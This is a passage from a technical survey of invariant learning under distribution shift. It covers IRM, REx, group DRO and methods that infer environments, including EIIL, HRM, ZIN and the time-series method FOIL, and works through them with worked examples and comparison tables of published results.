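With two environments and $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, the higher risk has weight 2 and the lower one has weight −1. In the river example, where the periods have $s=1$ and $s=4$, this weighted sum equals the risk at $s=7$, so the method trains the predictor for a period stormier than any in the data.

REx and group DRO can help under covariate shift. IRM usually can't, because the relation between all the inputs and the target is already stable, so IRM's constraint rules out nothing. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that REx doesn't distinguish between high risk caused by a poor fit and high risk caused by a noisy environment. It can therefore make predictions worse in a less noisy period to match the risk in a noisier one.

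### When stability pays

The river example shows how much the choice of objective matters. The table gives the squared error of each solution, with the penalties for IRM and REx at their strongest. The last two columns give the errors in two possible later periods. In one, $s$ rises to 9 and nothing else changes. In the other, $s$ is 1, but a new gauge measures the distance from a bridge down to the water, so its reading falls when the river rises ($X_2 = -Y + \text{noise}$).

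| Objective | Coefficients (rainfall, gauge) | Calm, $s=1$ | Stormy, $s=4$ | Later: $s=9$ | Later: gauge reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | (0.29, 0.71) | 0.59 | 0.84 | 1.24 | 5.49 |
| Group DRO | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 6.44 |
| REx | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| IRM | (1, 0) | 1 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

In the very stormy period, the best coefficients shift slightly, to (0.1, 0.9), but the (0.2, 0.8) predictor still has an error of only 1, compared with 9 for the stable predictor, which ignores the gauge. After the gauge is reversed, the (0.2, 0.8) predictor has an error of 6.44, compared with 1 for the stable predictor.

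A changing coefficient is therefore a poor reason to discard a feature. In this example, the stable predictor is useful mainly when the mechanism behind the discarded feature changes. As long as the gauge works as before, the (0.2, 0.8) predictor has error $0.64 + 0.04s$, which is higher than the stable predictor's error only when $s$ is below 2/3. The stable predictor's error is then lower by at most 0.64, but in stormy periods there is no limit to how much higher it can be.

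How often the mechanism changes also matters. If all later periods have $s=1$, the stable predictor has the lower average error only if the gauge is reversed in more than one period in 18. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) uses the original form of this example to argue that pursuing invariance recovers the process behind the target and predicts well in unseen environments. This is right for environments in which the gauge's behavior can change in any way, but the invariant predictor forecasts poorly if the gauge keeps working.

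REx relies entirely on the gauge, which IRM discards, because the two training periods differ in noise and only the gauge gives the same error in both. If the periods had differed in the accuracy of the gauge instead, requiring equal risks would have forced its coefficient to zero, and REx would have used rainfall alone. Knowing how the training periods differ therefore helps in choosing between the two methods.

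### The number of environments needed

The example has one unstable feature and two environments. With more unstable features, two environments are no longer enough. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved a threshold for linear classifiers with unlimited data. In their model, the label, +1 or −1, shifts the average of each feature. The shift is constant for the stable features and varies between environments for $d_e$ others. Let $E$ be the number of training environments:

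- If $E > d_e$, any linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint with a nonzero final layer ignores the unstable features, apart from degenerate cases.
- If $E \le d_e$ and the shifts are linearly independent, some representation that uses unstable features also satisfies the constraint. It has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor, so solving IRM perfectly gives the wrong answer.

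For example, suppose that two unstable features, A and B, have noise of variance 1. In the first period the label shifts A by 2 and B by 1, and in the second it shifts A by 1 and B by 2. Their sum shifts by 3 in both periods, so it satisfies the constraint. If both features shift by 1 in a third period, the sum shifts by 2 and violates the constraint, and no other weighted sum of A and B satisfies it across all three periods.

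Some false solutions are much worse than a predictor slightly contaminated by unstable features. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, below the threshold, a predictor can satisfy the constraint using *only* unstable features. It can also have a lower error rate than the best invariant predictor in every training environment where those features are informative enough.

Arjovsky and colleagues had already given $d - r + d/r$ as a sufficient number of environments for linear regression with $d$ inputs and a representation of rank $r$, which is seven for ten inputs and rank five. They considered this pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. But those experiments had few sources of instability, and Colored MNIST had only one. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect image or text data to have far more unstable features than environments. By their count, treating 20 years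 of data as 20 environments could rule out at most 19 unstable features, and only if the years differ enough.

### When the practical penalty misses the invariant solution

The threshold applies to the original two-level problem. IRMv1 can fail even when that problem has the right solution, as Kamath and colleagues prove with an abstract version of Colored MNIST. The target $Y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$ are copies of $Y$ that sometimes have the wrong sign. For $X_1$, this happens in 10% of cases. For $X_2$, it happens in 20% of cases in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

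The table shows what each predictor outputs when $X_1=+1$, and its loss, which is half the squared error. The last row is the solution that IRMv1 approaches as $\lambda$ grows.

| Predictor | Output if $X_2=+1$ | Output if $X_2=-1$ | Loss, 20% wrong | Loss, 25% wrong | Test loss, 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Two-level IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
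| IRMv1, large $\lambda$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on the unstable input even more than ERM does, because its penalty is based on a single average per environment. In the first training environment, the average target is 0.946 when both inputs are +1, and 0.385 when $X_1$ is +1 and $X_2$ is −1. IRMv1's predictor outputs 0.956 and 0.294, which is slightly too high in the first case and clearly too low in the second. When weighted by the output and by how often each case occurs, these errors cancel, regardless of how often $X_2$ is wrong. The penalty is therefore zero in every environment of this kind, although the predictor is not invariant. Adding any number of training environments in which $X_2$ is wrong less than 28% of the time does not change the solution.

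The failure in this example affects only the predictors' confidence. All three predictors give the same sign as $X_1$, so their yes-or-no decisions are equally accurate. Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 did about as well as ERM in a neural network trained on images of this kind. The failure was clearer when the network processed colour and shape separately.

Finite samples cause another problem. In a similar case with three environments, the limiting form of IRMv1 finds the right predictor when given the exact probabilities. When Kamath and colleagues changed these probabilities by at most half a percentage point, as sampling error might, the method returned a predictor that always outputs zero. A very large $\lambda$ is therefore risky with real data, while a small one leaves the predictor close to ERM. They knew of no principled way to choose $\lambda$.

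If several predictors are invariant, even the two-level problem can select one that doesn't have the lowest worst-case loss. In another of their constructions, one invariant predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the loss of a second ranges from about 0.455 to 0.50. IRM selects the second if it does better in the training environments.

### Non-linear features

With linear features, each new environment removes some false solutions, so enough environments will leave only the right one. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove anything similar for non-linear representations, and Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that this reasoning fails for them. They construct a representation that returns only the stable features for inputs near the training data and all the features everywhere else. On the training data it almost always agrees with the best invariant predictor, and its IRM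 penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of unstable features grows. In an environment far from every training environment, it behaves like ERM on nearly all inputs. If the unstable relations are strongly reversed there, its error rate can be about 97.5% or higher.

Rosenfeld and colleagues extend this result, like the linear one, to REx and similar objectives. The proof shows that such a predictor exists and scores well under the penalised objective, but not that gradient descent would find it, and real networks may well learn something simpler. Still, a low penalty on past data isn't evidence that a flexible model will be stable on unfamiliar data. They conclude that these methods are reliable only if the training environments roughly cover the possible ones, in which case ERM or group DRO should do just as well.

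Whether a relation that was stable in past periods will stay stable depends on how the distribution changes. Kamath and colleagues let the distribution depend on a parameter, which could be time, and show that continuous change is not enough to guarantee stability. In their example, a relation is invariant throughout the first quarter of the parameter's range but fails later, and no amount of data from the first quarter would reveal this. If the change is *analytic*, a much stricter kind of smoothness in which any stretch of the path determines the rest, then almost any two distinct environments are enough to identify all the predictors that are invariant over the whole range, at least when the inputs and the target take finitely many values. Slow physical change might be close to analytic, but the change caused by a new virus or a new law is unlikely to be.

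### Attempts to repair the objectives

Some later work changes the objective. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) combines invariance with an information-bottleneck constraint, which limits how much information the representation keeps about the inputs. The constraint can remove an unstable feature that duplicates a stable one. It should help less with the sum of A and B in the earlier example, because that sum makes predictions more accurate in both training periods. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) slightly changes the V-REx penalty to give it a firmer theoretical basis and a rule for setting its strength, but the modified penalty also yields an invariant predictor only under certain conditions.

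Other work keeps the objective and improves the optimisation. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* treats the environments as players in a game and searches for an equilibrium by letting each respond to the others in turn. Its accuracy was similar to or better than the original method's and varied much less between runs. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports results for two ways of training IRMv1. With the first, the training and test losses were 0.69 on all three classification tasks, the same as for a constant forecast of 50%. The second reduced the test loss to 0.51 and 0.47 on two of the tasks, compared with 1.16 and 0.73 for ERM, but left it at 0.69 on the third. A rival objective proposed in the same paper did better on all three.

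So poor optimisation explains some of the disappointing results, but not the failures that Kamath et al. and Rosenfeld et al. prove for exact solutions, where a better optimiser would only find the wrong predictor more reliably.

More recent papers focus more on the environments. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) estimates a probability for each set of features instead of selecting one. With few environments, several sets may be invariant, and the method spreads the probability over them. This doesn't resolve the ambiguity, but it shows the analyst that the data are insufficient to single out one set. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) avoids IRM for graph data because well-defined environments are rarely available.

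Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, construct their environments as groups of reasoning problems that share the same logic. This approach is attractive when one can rewrite a problem without changing its answer, but an analyst working with historical records, such as those of an economy or a flu season, has to choose good periods from those that occurred. Cheng et al. also describe V-REx as more stable in practice than IRM.

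### Why adjacent time windows make weak environments

Yao and colleagues adapted IRM and group DRO to data over time by sliding a window of fixed length along the record and treating each position as an environment. Ten years of data and a three-year window give eight environments, but neighbouring windows overlap by two years. The adapted methods showed no clear advantage over ERM on most tasks.

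Suppose that in the river example $s$ is 1 for the first five years and 4 for the last five. The average values of $s$ in the eight windows are 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4. There are only two regimes, although these averages look like gradual drift. The gradient in a mixed window is a weighted average of the gradients in the two regimes, so a predictor with zero gradient in both regimes has zero gradient in every window. The six extra windows therefore rule out no additional predictors. An analyst who compares the number of environments with the number of unstable features should count two environments here, not eight.

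Neighbouring windows also differ too little. If the only environments are the two middle windows, with $s=2$ and $s=3$, ERM learns the same coefficients as from $s=1$ and $s=4$, but the IRMv1 penalty on them is nine times smaller, because the difference in $s$ is a third as large and the penalty scales with its square. The variance penalty in V-REx shrinks by the same factor. A larger $\lambda$ would restore the penalty but would also magnify the sampling error, to which IRMv1 is already sensitive. Overlap also makes the windows less suitable for forecasting, because the last year falls into only one window and most earlier years into three, so the training loss gives little weight to what is often the most relevant data.

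Separate windows avoid the overlap but can still hide the change that matters. In the earlier example of searches and illness, every calendar year has the same mix of seasons, so the relation looks stable from year to year, and all three objectives would keep the searches. The relation fails when the model runs only in summer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments don't vary the right factors. Winter and summer would make better environments than years. Dividing the record into smaller groups isn't a safe remedy, because the risk estimates become noisy.

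The periods are usually best defined as a few large blocks on either side of dated events, such as a new policy or a replaced instrument, with the transition left out. The analyst can fit an ordinary regression in each block before training anything more elaborate. If the coefficients differ by no more than sampling error, there is almost no difference between blocks to penalize. If they differ by more, the analyst needs to find out why, because the rainfall coefficient changed with the weather even in a good model.

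## Inferring environments when none are labelled

An analyst can divide data into environments at a dated event only if the event is known. Conditions may also alternate within a period, as when two kinds of gauge are in use at once and nobody records which one took each reading. *Environment inference* splits such data into groups that can serve as environments. Most methods infer the groups from a model's errors, because an ordinary model tends to make errors on cases where a spurious feature fails to predict the outcome.

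### Splitting the data by a model's errors

IRM takes the environments as given and looks for a model with a small penalty. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, first do the reverse. They take a model as given and look for the environments that make its penalty as large as possible. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$, usually by ERM, and freeze it.
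2. Give each training case $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$. Adjust these probabilities to maximise the IRMv1 penalty of the reference model:

$$\max_{q} \; \sum_e \left\| \nabla_{w}\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(e)\, \ell\big(w\,\tilde\Phi(x_i),\, y_i\big)\Big|_{w=1} \right\|$$

3. Fix the probabilities and train a new model from scratch on the inferred environments, using IRM or group DRO.

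In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the training labels better than the digit's shape does, so an ERM reference model relies almost entirely on colour. Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model uses only a spurious feature, the split that most violates invariance separates examples where this feature matches the label from examples where it doesn't. Colour then matches the label in every image of one group and in none of the other, while shape matches it in 75% of each. Training IRM on these two groups therefore favours a predictor that uses shape and ignores colour.

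The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is for a method that knows the true environments or groups.

| Task and measure | ERM | EIIL | True labels known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test | 13.8 | 68.4 | 65.5 (IRM) |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.3 | 78.7 | 84.6 (group DRO) |
| CivilComments, worst group | 61.6 | 67.0 | 69.8 (group DRO) |

Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most birds appear on their usual background, and the training set has only 56 waterbirds on land. EIIL put most of the mismatched pictures into the same environment without using background labels. CivilComments is a set of online comments that the model has to classify as toxic or not. On Colored MNIST, EIIL's lead over IRM is about as large as the variation between runs, but a small lead is plausible because the inferred environments differ from each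 other much more than the original ones do. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) also reports that EIIL's environments can improve on the original ones on Colored MNIST, and that they make invariant training possible on data from a single environment.

These results are somewhat optimistic. For CivilComments, Creager and colleagues tuned every method on worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels for the validation data.

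EIIL also depends on the reference model relying on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues varied the share of labels flipped at random in Colored MNIST. With more than 20% flipped, colour predicts the label better than shape does, and EIIL matched or beat IRM. With less than 10% flipped, shape is the better predictor, so the reference model learned shape. EIIL then separated the images by whether shape matched the label, which made shape look unstable and colour look stable. EIIL's test accuracy was poor, while plain ERM did well. When they supplied a reference model that used only colour, EIIL worked at every noise level. On Waterbirds, EIIL worked better with a reference model that was not fully trained, perhaps because networks learn easy features such as the background first.

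EIIL helps most when the ERM solution is badly wrong and can do harm when it is right. An analyst without data from a changed distribution can't easily tell which is the case.

### Clustering and training in turn

Heterogeneous risk minimisation (HRM) doesn't need a reference model that relies on the spurious feature from the start. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, divide the inputs into a stable part and an unstable part, and improve the division and the environments in turn:

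1. Fit several regressions of the target on the unstable part, which at first contains all the inputs. Assign each case to the regressions in proportion to how well they predict it, refit them with these weights, and repeat until the groups settle. This is the *EM algorithm* for a mixture of regressions, and each regression defines one environment.
2. Train a predictor across these environments. It has a weight between 0 and 1 on every input, and a penalty on differences between the environments in the gradient of the loss. Inputs that keep a high weight form the stable part.
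3. Move the other inputs to the unstable part and return to step 1.

The river example shows why it helps to cluster on the unstable part alone. Suppose the weather is always calm ($s=1$), but half the readings come from the old gauge and half from the reversed one. Regression on rainfall and the gauge gives coefficients of (0.5, 0.5) for the old gauge and (0.5, −0.5) for the reversed one. Regression on the gauge alone gives 0.67 and −0.67. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily two distributions can be told apart, is 3 between the two gauges' regressions with rainfall included and 4 without it. Leaving out rainfall therefore makes it easier to tell which gauge took a reading. Liu, Hu and colleagues prove that leaving out the stable inputs never makes the environments harder to tell apart, if those inputs are at least as useful across environments as within one.

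They tested HRM on 2,000 simulated cases. In 95% of them an unstable input rose with the target, and in the other 5% it fell as the target rose. Across ten test environments, HRM's largest error was 0.47, the same as for IRM given the true environments, compared with 0.61 for both ERM and EIIL. Without the feedback from training to clustering, HRM's largest error was 0.58, so most of its gain over ERM came from repeating the two steps. Creager and colleagues had tried alternating updates in their own method and found no benefit.

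Inferred environments can be better than labelled ones if the labels are too coarse. Liu, Hu and colleagues give an invented example with photographs of cats and dogs by two photographers. Each labelled environment is a mixture in which 90% of the cats are by water and 90% of the dogs are on grass. The photographers' signatures go with different animals in the two environments, so comparing the environments shows that the signature is unstable. Showing that the background is also unstable would require splitting each mixture into its parts.

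HRM selects among raw inputs, so it suits tables of meaningful variables better than images or long time series. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) also alternates between the two tasks but infers the environments with a neural network, which it discards after training.

### Two processes that produce the same data

No method of this kind can succeed in general. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that pooled inputs and labels alone never determine which features are stable. Their example has the same structure as Colored MNIST. Suppose an analyst sees only these frequencies:

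| Shape matches label | Colour matches label | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
| Yes | No | 11.25% |
| No | Yes | 21.25% |
| No | No | 3.75% |

Two different processes produce exactly this table when each has two environments of equal size:

- Shape determines the label, with 25% noise. The label then determines colour, which matches it in 80% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other. Shape is stable and colour is spurious.
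- Colour determines the label, with 15% noise. The label then determines shape, which matches it in 80% of cases in one environment and 70% in the other. Colour is stable and shape is spurious.

A method that receives only the pooled data must treat both cases alike, so it will be wrong in at least one. If the environments are labelled, the analyst can see whether the match with shape or the match with colour changes from one environment to another.

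Lin and colleagues built image datasets from both processes. In the test data, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL succeeds on the first dataset and fails on the second for the same reason. In both, the reference model relies on colour because colour predicts the label better, and EIIL then trains the final model to ignore colour.

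The general proof relies on the fact that any joint distribution can be factored in more than one order. With one stable feature $X_v$ and one spurious feature $X_s$,

$$P(X_v)\,P(Y\mid X_v)\,P(X_s\mid X_v,Y) \;=\; P(X_s)\,P(Y\mid X_s)\,P(X_v\mid X_s,Y)$$

The left side describes a process in which $X_v$ produces the target, and the right side describes one in which $X_s$ produces it. Both processes fit the data perfectly, so we can't tell which is correct by collecting more of the same data.

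Every method that works without environment labels must therefore assume something about which relations are unstable. EIIL assumes that a model trained in the ordinary way relies on spurious features. HRM assumes that the target's relation to spurious features differs more between clusters than its relation to stable features. Either assumption may be reasonable in a particular application, but the analyst has to defend it with knowledge from outside the data.

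### Side information and timestamps

Lin and colleagues show that an extra variable $Z$, such as a time or a location, can restore identifiability. Their method, also called ZIN, learns a function $\rho$ that assigns cases to $K$ environments using $Z$ alone. Let $R$ be the average loss, $R_k$ the part of it from environment $k$, $\Phi$ the representation, $w$ the shared final layer and $w_k$ a final layer fitted only to environment $k$. The objective is

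$$\min_{w,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\; R(w,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(w,\Phi)-R_k(w_k,\Phi)\big]$$

The bracket is the amount by which a separate final layer would reduce the loss in environment $k$, and it is zero if the shared layer is already the best one there. Maximising the penalty over $\rho$ finds the split on which the current features are least stable. In their experiments, Lin and colleagues replaced the bracket with a squared gradient, chose the split while fitting an ERM model, and then kept it fixed during the invariant training. This procedure is close to EIIL. The main difference is that EIIL can assign each case to any environment, while ZIN must give cases with the same $Z$ the same assignment.

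Two conditions on $Z$ matter. Write $H(Y\mid X)$ for the uncertainty about the target that remains once $X$ is known.

- **$Z$ must not split the stable relation.** For every possible assignment, $H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z)) = H(Y\mid X_v)$. Once the stable features are known, $Z$ gives no further information about the target.
- **$Z$ must split every spurious relation.** For each spurious feature there must be some assignment that makes $H(Y\mid X_s,\rho(Z))$ clearly smaller than $H(Y\mid X_s)$.

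Lin and colleagues prove that, for feature selection with a sufficiently flexible model and under some further assumptions, these conditions are enough for ZIN to find the stable features. They also prove that both conditions are necessary, because ZIN discards stable features if the first fails and keeps spurious ones if the second fails. A direct cause or direct effect of the target is therefore a bad choice for $Z$. An assignment that can depend freely on each case's inputs and target, as EIIL's can, is also a bad choice because it can sort the cases by the target itself. Invariant causal prediction has the same restriction.

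A timestamp meets the first condition if the target's mechanism is constant and no unrecorded cause varies with time, and it meets the second if every spurious relation changed at some point in the record. Suppose that searches are the only input in the example of searches and illness. The week of the year fails the first condition because it indicates the season, which affects illness directly. The calendar year meets the first condition but fails the second, because every year has the same mix of seasons. If the analyst adds the season as an input, the week of the year meets both conditions, and ZIN can base its predictions on the season.

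Timestamps have another weakness in finite samples. Each record may have a unique timestamp, so a very flexible $\rho$ could still assign each record to an environment individually. Lin and colleagues used a small network, which favours assignments that change slowly with time.

In a simulation from the ZIN paper, a stable feature agreed with the target 90% of the time, while a spurious feature agreed 99.9% of the time in the first half of the record and 70% in the second. In the worst of four test environments, ERM was 57% accurate and EIIL 17%. ZIN with time as $Z$ was 85% accurate, the same as IRM with the true halves. When the spurious feature's agreement in the second half was 90% instead, ZIN and IRM both fell to 76%. Inferring the environments made almost no difference to accuracy in either case, but the smaller change over time gave both methods less evidence that the feature was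 spurious.

The choice of $Z$ had a much larger effect. In a similar simulation, the spurious relation varied along only one of two map coordinates. Worst-case accuracy was 77% when $Z$ was that coordinate, 17% when $Z$ was the other coordinate, and 59% when the assignment could use the inputs and the target.

Lin and colleagues also compared ZIN with other methods on real house prices. They trained on houses built from 1900 to 1950 and tested on houses built in the next 50 years, with the year built as $Z$. They normalised prices among houses of the same age, which removes any direct effect of the year on the average price and so makes the first condition more plausible. ZIN's mean squared error was 0.33, compared with 0.46 for HRM, 0.48 for ERM and 0.96 for EIIL. IRM, with decades as its environments, had an error of 0.45. This is only a partial test of forecasting, because a house built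 later isn't necessarily sold later.

### Identifying latent variables

A related approach includes the hidden variables in a model of how the data arise and infers them by fitting the model. It faces the same ambiguity.

In *Recovering Latent Causal Factor for Generalization to Distributional Shifts*, Sun, Wu and colleagues assume that two hidden factors produce each image. One, such as an animal's shape, also determines the label. The other, such as the background, is correlated with the first because of a hidden confounder like the weather. A photographer who works on sunny mornings may find mostly dogs on grass, while one who works on snowy evenings may find mostly cats on snow. Sun and colleagues prove that their model can recover the causal factor without mixing in the background, up to a harmless change of scale and order. The proof requires, among other things, that the images determine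 both factors apart from noise and that the correlation between the factors varies enough between environments. There must be at least as many environments as the confounder has values.

This result still requires each training case to be labelled with the environment it came from. The label doesn't have to describe how the environments differ, so a number identifying the photographer would be enough.

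*Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studies recommendation from a log of past choices without environment labels. It divides a user's preferences into a stable part $z_1$ and a part $z_2$ that responds to a latent environment. If the model is unrestricted, the log can't determine this division or the environment itself, however much data it contains. For example, another model could store $z_1+z_2$ in place of $z_1$ and subtract $z_2$ before scoring the items. Both models would predict the same choices for every user, but in the second one the supposedly stable part would change with the environment. Similarly, any smooth and reversible relabelling of the environment fits the log equally well.

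Wang and colleagues require the distribution of the environment to belong to the exponential family, with parameters that depend on observed facts about the user. They also require the sensitive preferences to follow polynomial equations whose coefficients depend on the same facts. If these forms are correct, the observed facts vary enough, and the part of the model that turns preferences into scores is well behaved, the log determines the sensitive preferences up to reordering their components and rescaling each one. In tests on three datasets, their method outperformed thirteen others on all twelve measures of accuracy under shift, with gains of up to 25.6% over the best competitor.

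Observed facts about the user have the role here that $Z$ has in ZIN, but the aim is different. ZIN discards features whose relation to the target changes. The recommender keeps the sensitive preferences and averages its predictions over the likely environments. (Other methods store a fixed set of inferred environments in a learned codebook.)

The method assumes that only the mix of user characteristics changes in later data, and that every combination of characteristics that occurs later already occurred in training. The distribution of the environment given those characteristics must stay the same. A seasonal change in who uses a service could meet these conditions, but a new policy that changes what the same users want would not, unless the recorded characteristics reflected it. Good rankings don't prove that the inferred environments are the true ones, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge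 that the identifiability requirement can't be checked directly.

### FOIL, a method for time series

FOIL (Liu et al., 2024) adapts environment inference to forecasting time series in which some causes are always missing from the inputs.

Most invariant methods assume *sufficiency*, which means that the target equals a function of the stable inputs plus independent noise, $Y=g(X_I)+\varepsilon$. An unobserved cause $Z$, such as an epidemic, can make a stable relation look unstable, as in the flu example. It also violates sufficiency, because the stable inputs no longer account for all the systematic variation. (This $Z$ is a missing cause of the target, unlike the side information in ZIN.) A flexible model may then attribute the effect of $Z$ to inputs that happened to coincide with it in the training data.

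**A loss that ignores level and scale.** FOIL aims at the part of the target that the inputs can predict, $Y^{\text{suf}}$. It treats the values to be forecast, such as the next 16 weeks, as one window and assumes that

$$Y=\alpha(Z)\,Y^{\text{suf}}+\beta(Z)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constant within the window. The missing cause can stretch the whole curve or move it up and down, but can't change its shape. FOIL then standardises the forecast $\hat Y$ and the actual values $Y$ separately. From each, it subtracts the mean over the window and divides by the standard deviation. The loss is the mean squared difference:

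$$\ell_{\text{suf}}(\hat Y,Y)=\frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\left(\frac{\hat Y_j-\mu(\hat Y)}{\sigma(\hat Y)}-\frac{Y_j-\mu(Y)}{\sigma(Y)}\right)^{2}=2(1-r)$$

Here $h$ is the length of the window and $r$ is the correlation between forecast and actual values within it. If the forecast is 1%, 2% and 3% and the actual values are 3%, 5% and 7%, the loss is zero, because an epidemic with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$ would explain the difference. The assumption fails if an outbreak begins halfway through the window, since this changes the shape of the curve. Liu and colleagues suggest relaxing the assumption by dividing the window into shorter segments.

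**Inferring the environments.** The forecasting model consists of a representation $\phi$, which can be any deep network for time series, and a final regressor $\rho$. FOIL assigns environments at random to begin with, then alternates between training this model and revising the environments. To revise them, it freezes $\phi$ and does the following:

1. Fit a separate regressor for each environment to the windows currently assigned to it, using the standardised loss.
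2. Reassign each window to the environment whose regressor predicts it with the smallest loss.
3. Take a majority vote. Each window receives the most common environment among its neighbours in time, up to a chosen distance on either side.

The vote reflects the idea that conditions usually persist, and it keeps the environments from following random noise. Steps 1 and 2 of FOIL sort windows by their errors, which depend on the target, and Lin and colleagues' impossibility result shows that unrestricted sorting of this kind can fail. With a large enough neighbourhood, the vote restricts the sorting by making the environment nearly a function of time.

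**Training the forecaster.** Write $R^e_{\text{suf}}$ for the average standardised loss in environment $e$, and $R_{\text{ERM}}$ for the ordinary squared error on the original target. The final loss is

$$\min_{\rho,\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_e\big[R^e_{\text{suf}}\big]+\lambda_1 R_{\text{ERM}}+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e_{\text{suf}}\big)$$

The first term trains the model to forecast the right shape but doesn't constrain the forecast's level or scale, so the second term is needed. The third is the V-REx penalty on differences between environments. At forecasting time, FOIL uses only $\phi$ and $\rho$ and doesn't require the current environment as an input.

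On weekly US flu data with two environments, FOIL put more of the winter weeks in one and more of the summer weeks in the other. It also put more of the 2009 pandemic weeks in the winter environment, which Liu and colleagues consider reasonable because the pandemic resembled a winter flu season. Splitting the weeks by calendar date would have produced most of the same split, but not the placement of the pandemic weeks.

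### Where FOIL's gains come from

Liu and colleagues compared FOIL with other methods on four datasets: daily exchange rates (Exchange), weekly flu visits (ILI) and hourly temperatures of electricity transformers in two Chinese counties (ETTh1 and ETTh2). Every method in this comparison used Informer, a transformer network for long forecasts, as its backbone. For methods that need environment labels, they split the training period into equal segments and treated each segment as an environment.

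One competitor was RevIN (reversible instance normalisation), which does not use environments. It subtracts the mean of each input window and divides by the window's standard deviation, then reverses both steps on the network's forecast. If an exchange rate varies around 1.2 in training and around 1.5 later, the network receives similar deviations from the mean in both periods, and reversing the normalisation returns the forecast to the current level.

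The table gives each method's mean squared error. The last row is RevIN's reduction in error relative to ERM, as a share of FOIL's reduction.

| Method | Exchange | ILI | ETTh1 | ETTh2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.782 | 3.974 | 0.965 | 3.070 |
| IRM | 0.716 | 3.608 | 0.495 | 2.910 |
| EIIL | 0.540 | 3.251 | 0.673 | 1.252 |
| RevIN | 0.169 | 1.350 | 0.108 | 0.236 |
| IRM with RevIN | 0.160 | 1.328 | 0.105 | 0.234 |
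| EIIL with RevIN | 0.170 | 1.205 | 0.097 | 0.343 |
| FOIL | 0.136 | 1.047 | 0.088 | 0.210 |
| *RevIN's share* | 95% | 90% | 98% | 99% |

RevIN alone achieves nearly all of the improvement, and FOIL includes RevIN, according to the paper's appendix. The fairer measure of what FOIL adds is its improvement over RevIN, which is 11% on ETTh2 and 19% to 22% on the other datasets. The V-REx penalty, the third term of FOIL's loss, had almost no effect when applied to equal time segments without normalisation. It reduced the error on Exchange from 0.782 to 0.781.

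The improvements over ERM also depend on starting with a weak model. PatchTST alone, a newer network that already includes RevIN, matches Informer with FOIL on Exchange at the same forecast length and has a lower error on the other three datasets. Adding FOIL to PatchTST reduced its error by 10% to 31% on average, compared with 76% to 85% for Informer.

Some of the published figures disagree. FOIL's error with Informer is 0.136 on Exchange and 0.210 on ETTh2 in the comparison above, but 0.142 and 0.222 in the paper's main results for the same forecast length. With the higher figures, its lead over the best competitor falls from about 10% to between 5% and 6% on these two datasets. In the ILI column, ERM's error matches the main result for 12 weeks, while FOIL's matches the one for 16 weeks. RevIN's share stays at about 90% whichever of these two errors is corrected.

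Liu and colleagues also removed parts of FOIL one at a time. Removing the standardised loss did the most harm, and removing environment inference, so that all the data formed one environment, did less. Keeping the inference but removing the majority vote gave worse forecasts on every dataset than removing the inference entirely. Sorting windows by their errors was therefore harmful unless the vote constrained it, as one would expect from the impossibility result. With a single environment the variance penalty is zero, so the version without inference is essentially a normalised forecaster with a different loss, not an invariant method.

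Liu and colleagues argue that, during training, the standardised loss can remove the effects of events that RevIN cannot correct for, such as an epidemic that starts after the input window ends. RevIN takes its mean and standard deviation from the input window, so it can correct only for changes already visible there, whereas the standardised loss uses the mean and standard deviation of the actual outcome. Liu and colleagues also point out that FOIL did better than IRM and EIIL combined with RevIN, and that removing the standardised loss hurt performance most.

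The argument is sound for training, but the outcome isn't available when the model makes a forecast, so the loss can't help the model anticipate the level that an unforeseen epidemic will produce. At best, the loss stops past epidemics from distorting what the model learns about the shape of the curve. The comparison with the combined methods also doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because FOIL infers environments differently and adds a layer of learnable weights on the inputs.

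Input normalisation takes little work and should come first for a series whose level drifts. An analyst who then adds inferred environments should compare the result with the same normalised model trained with the same loss on a single environment.

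## Separating the environment from the signal and adjusting for it

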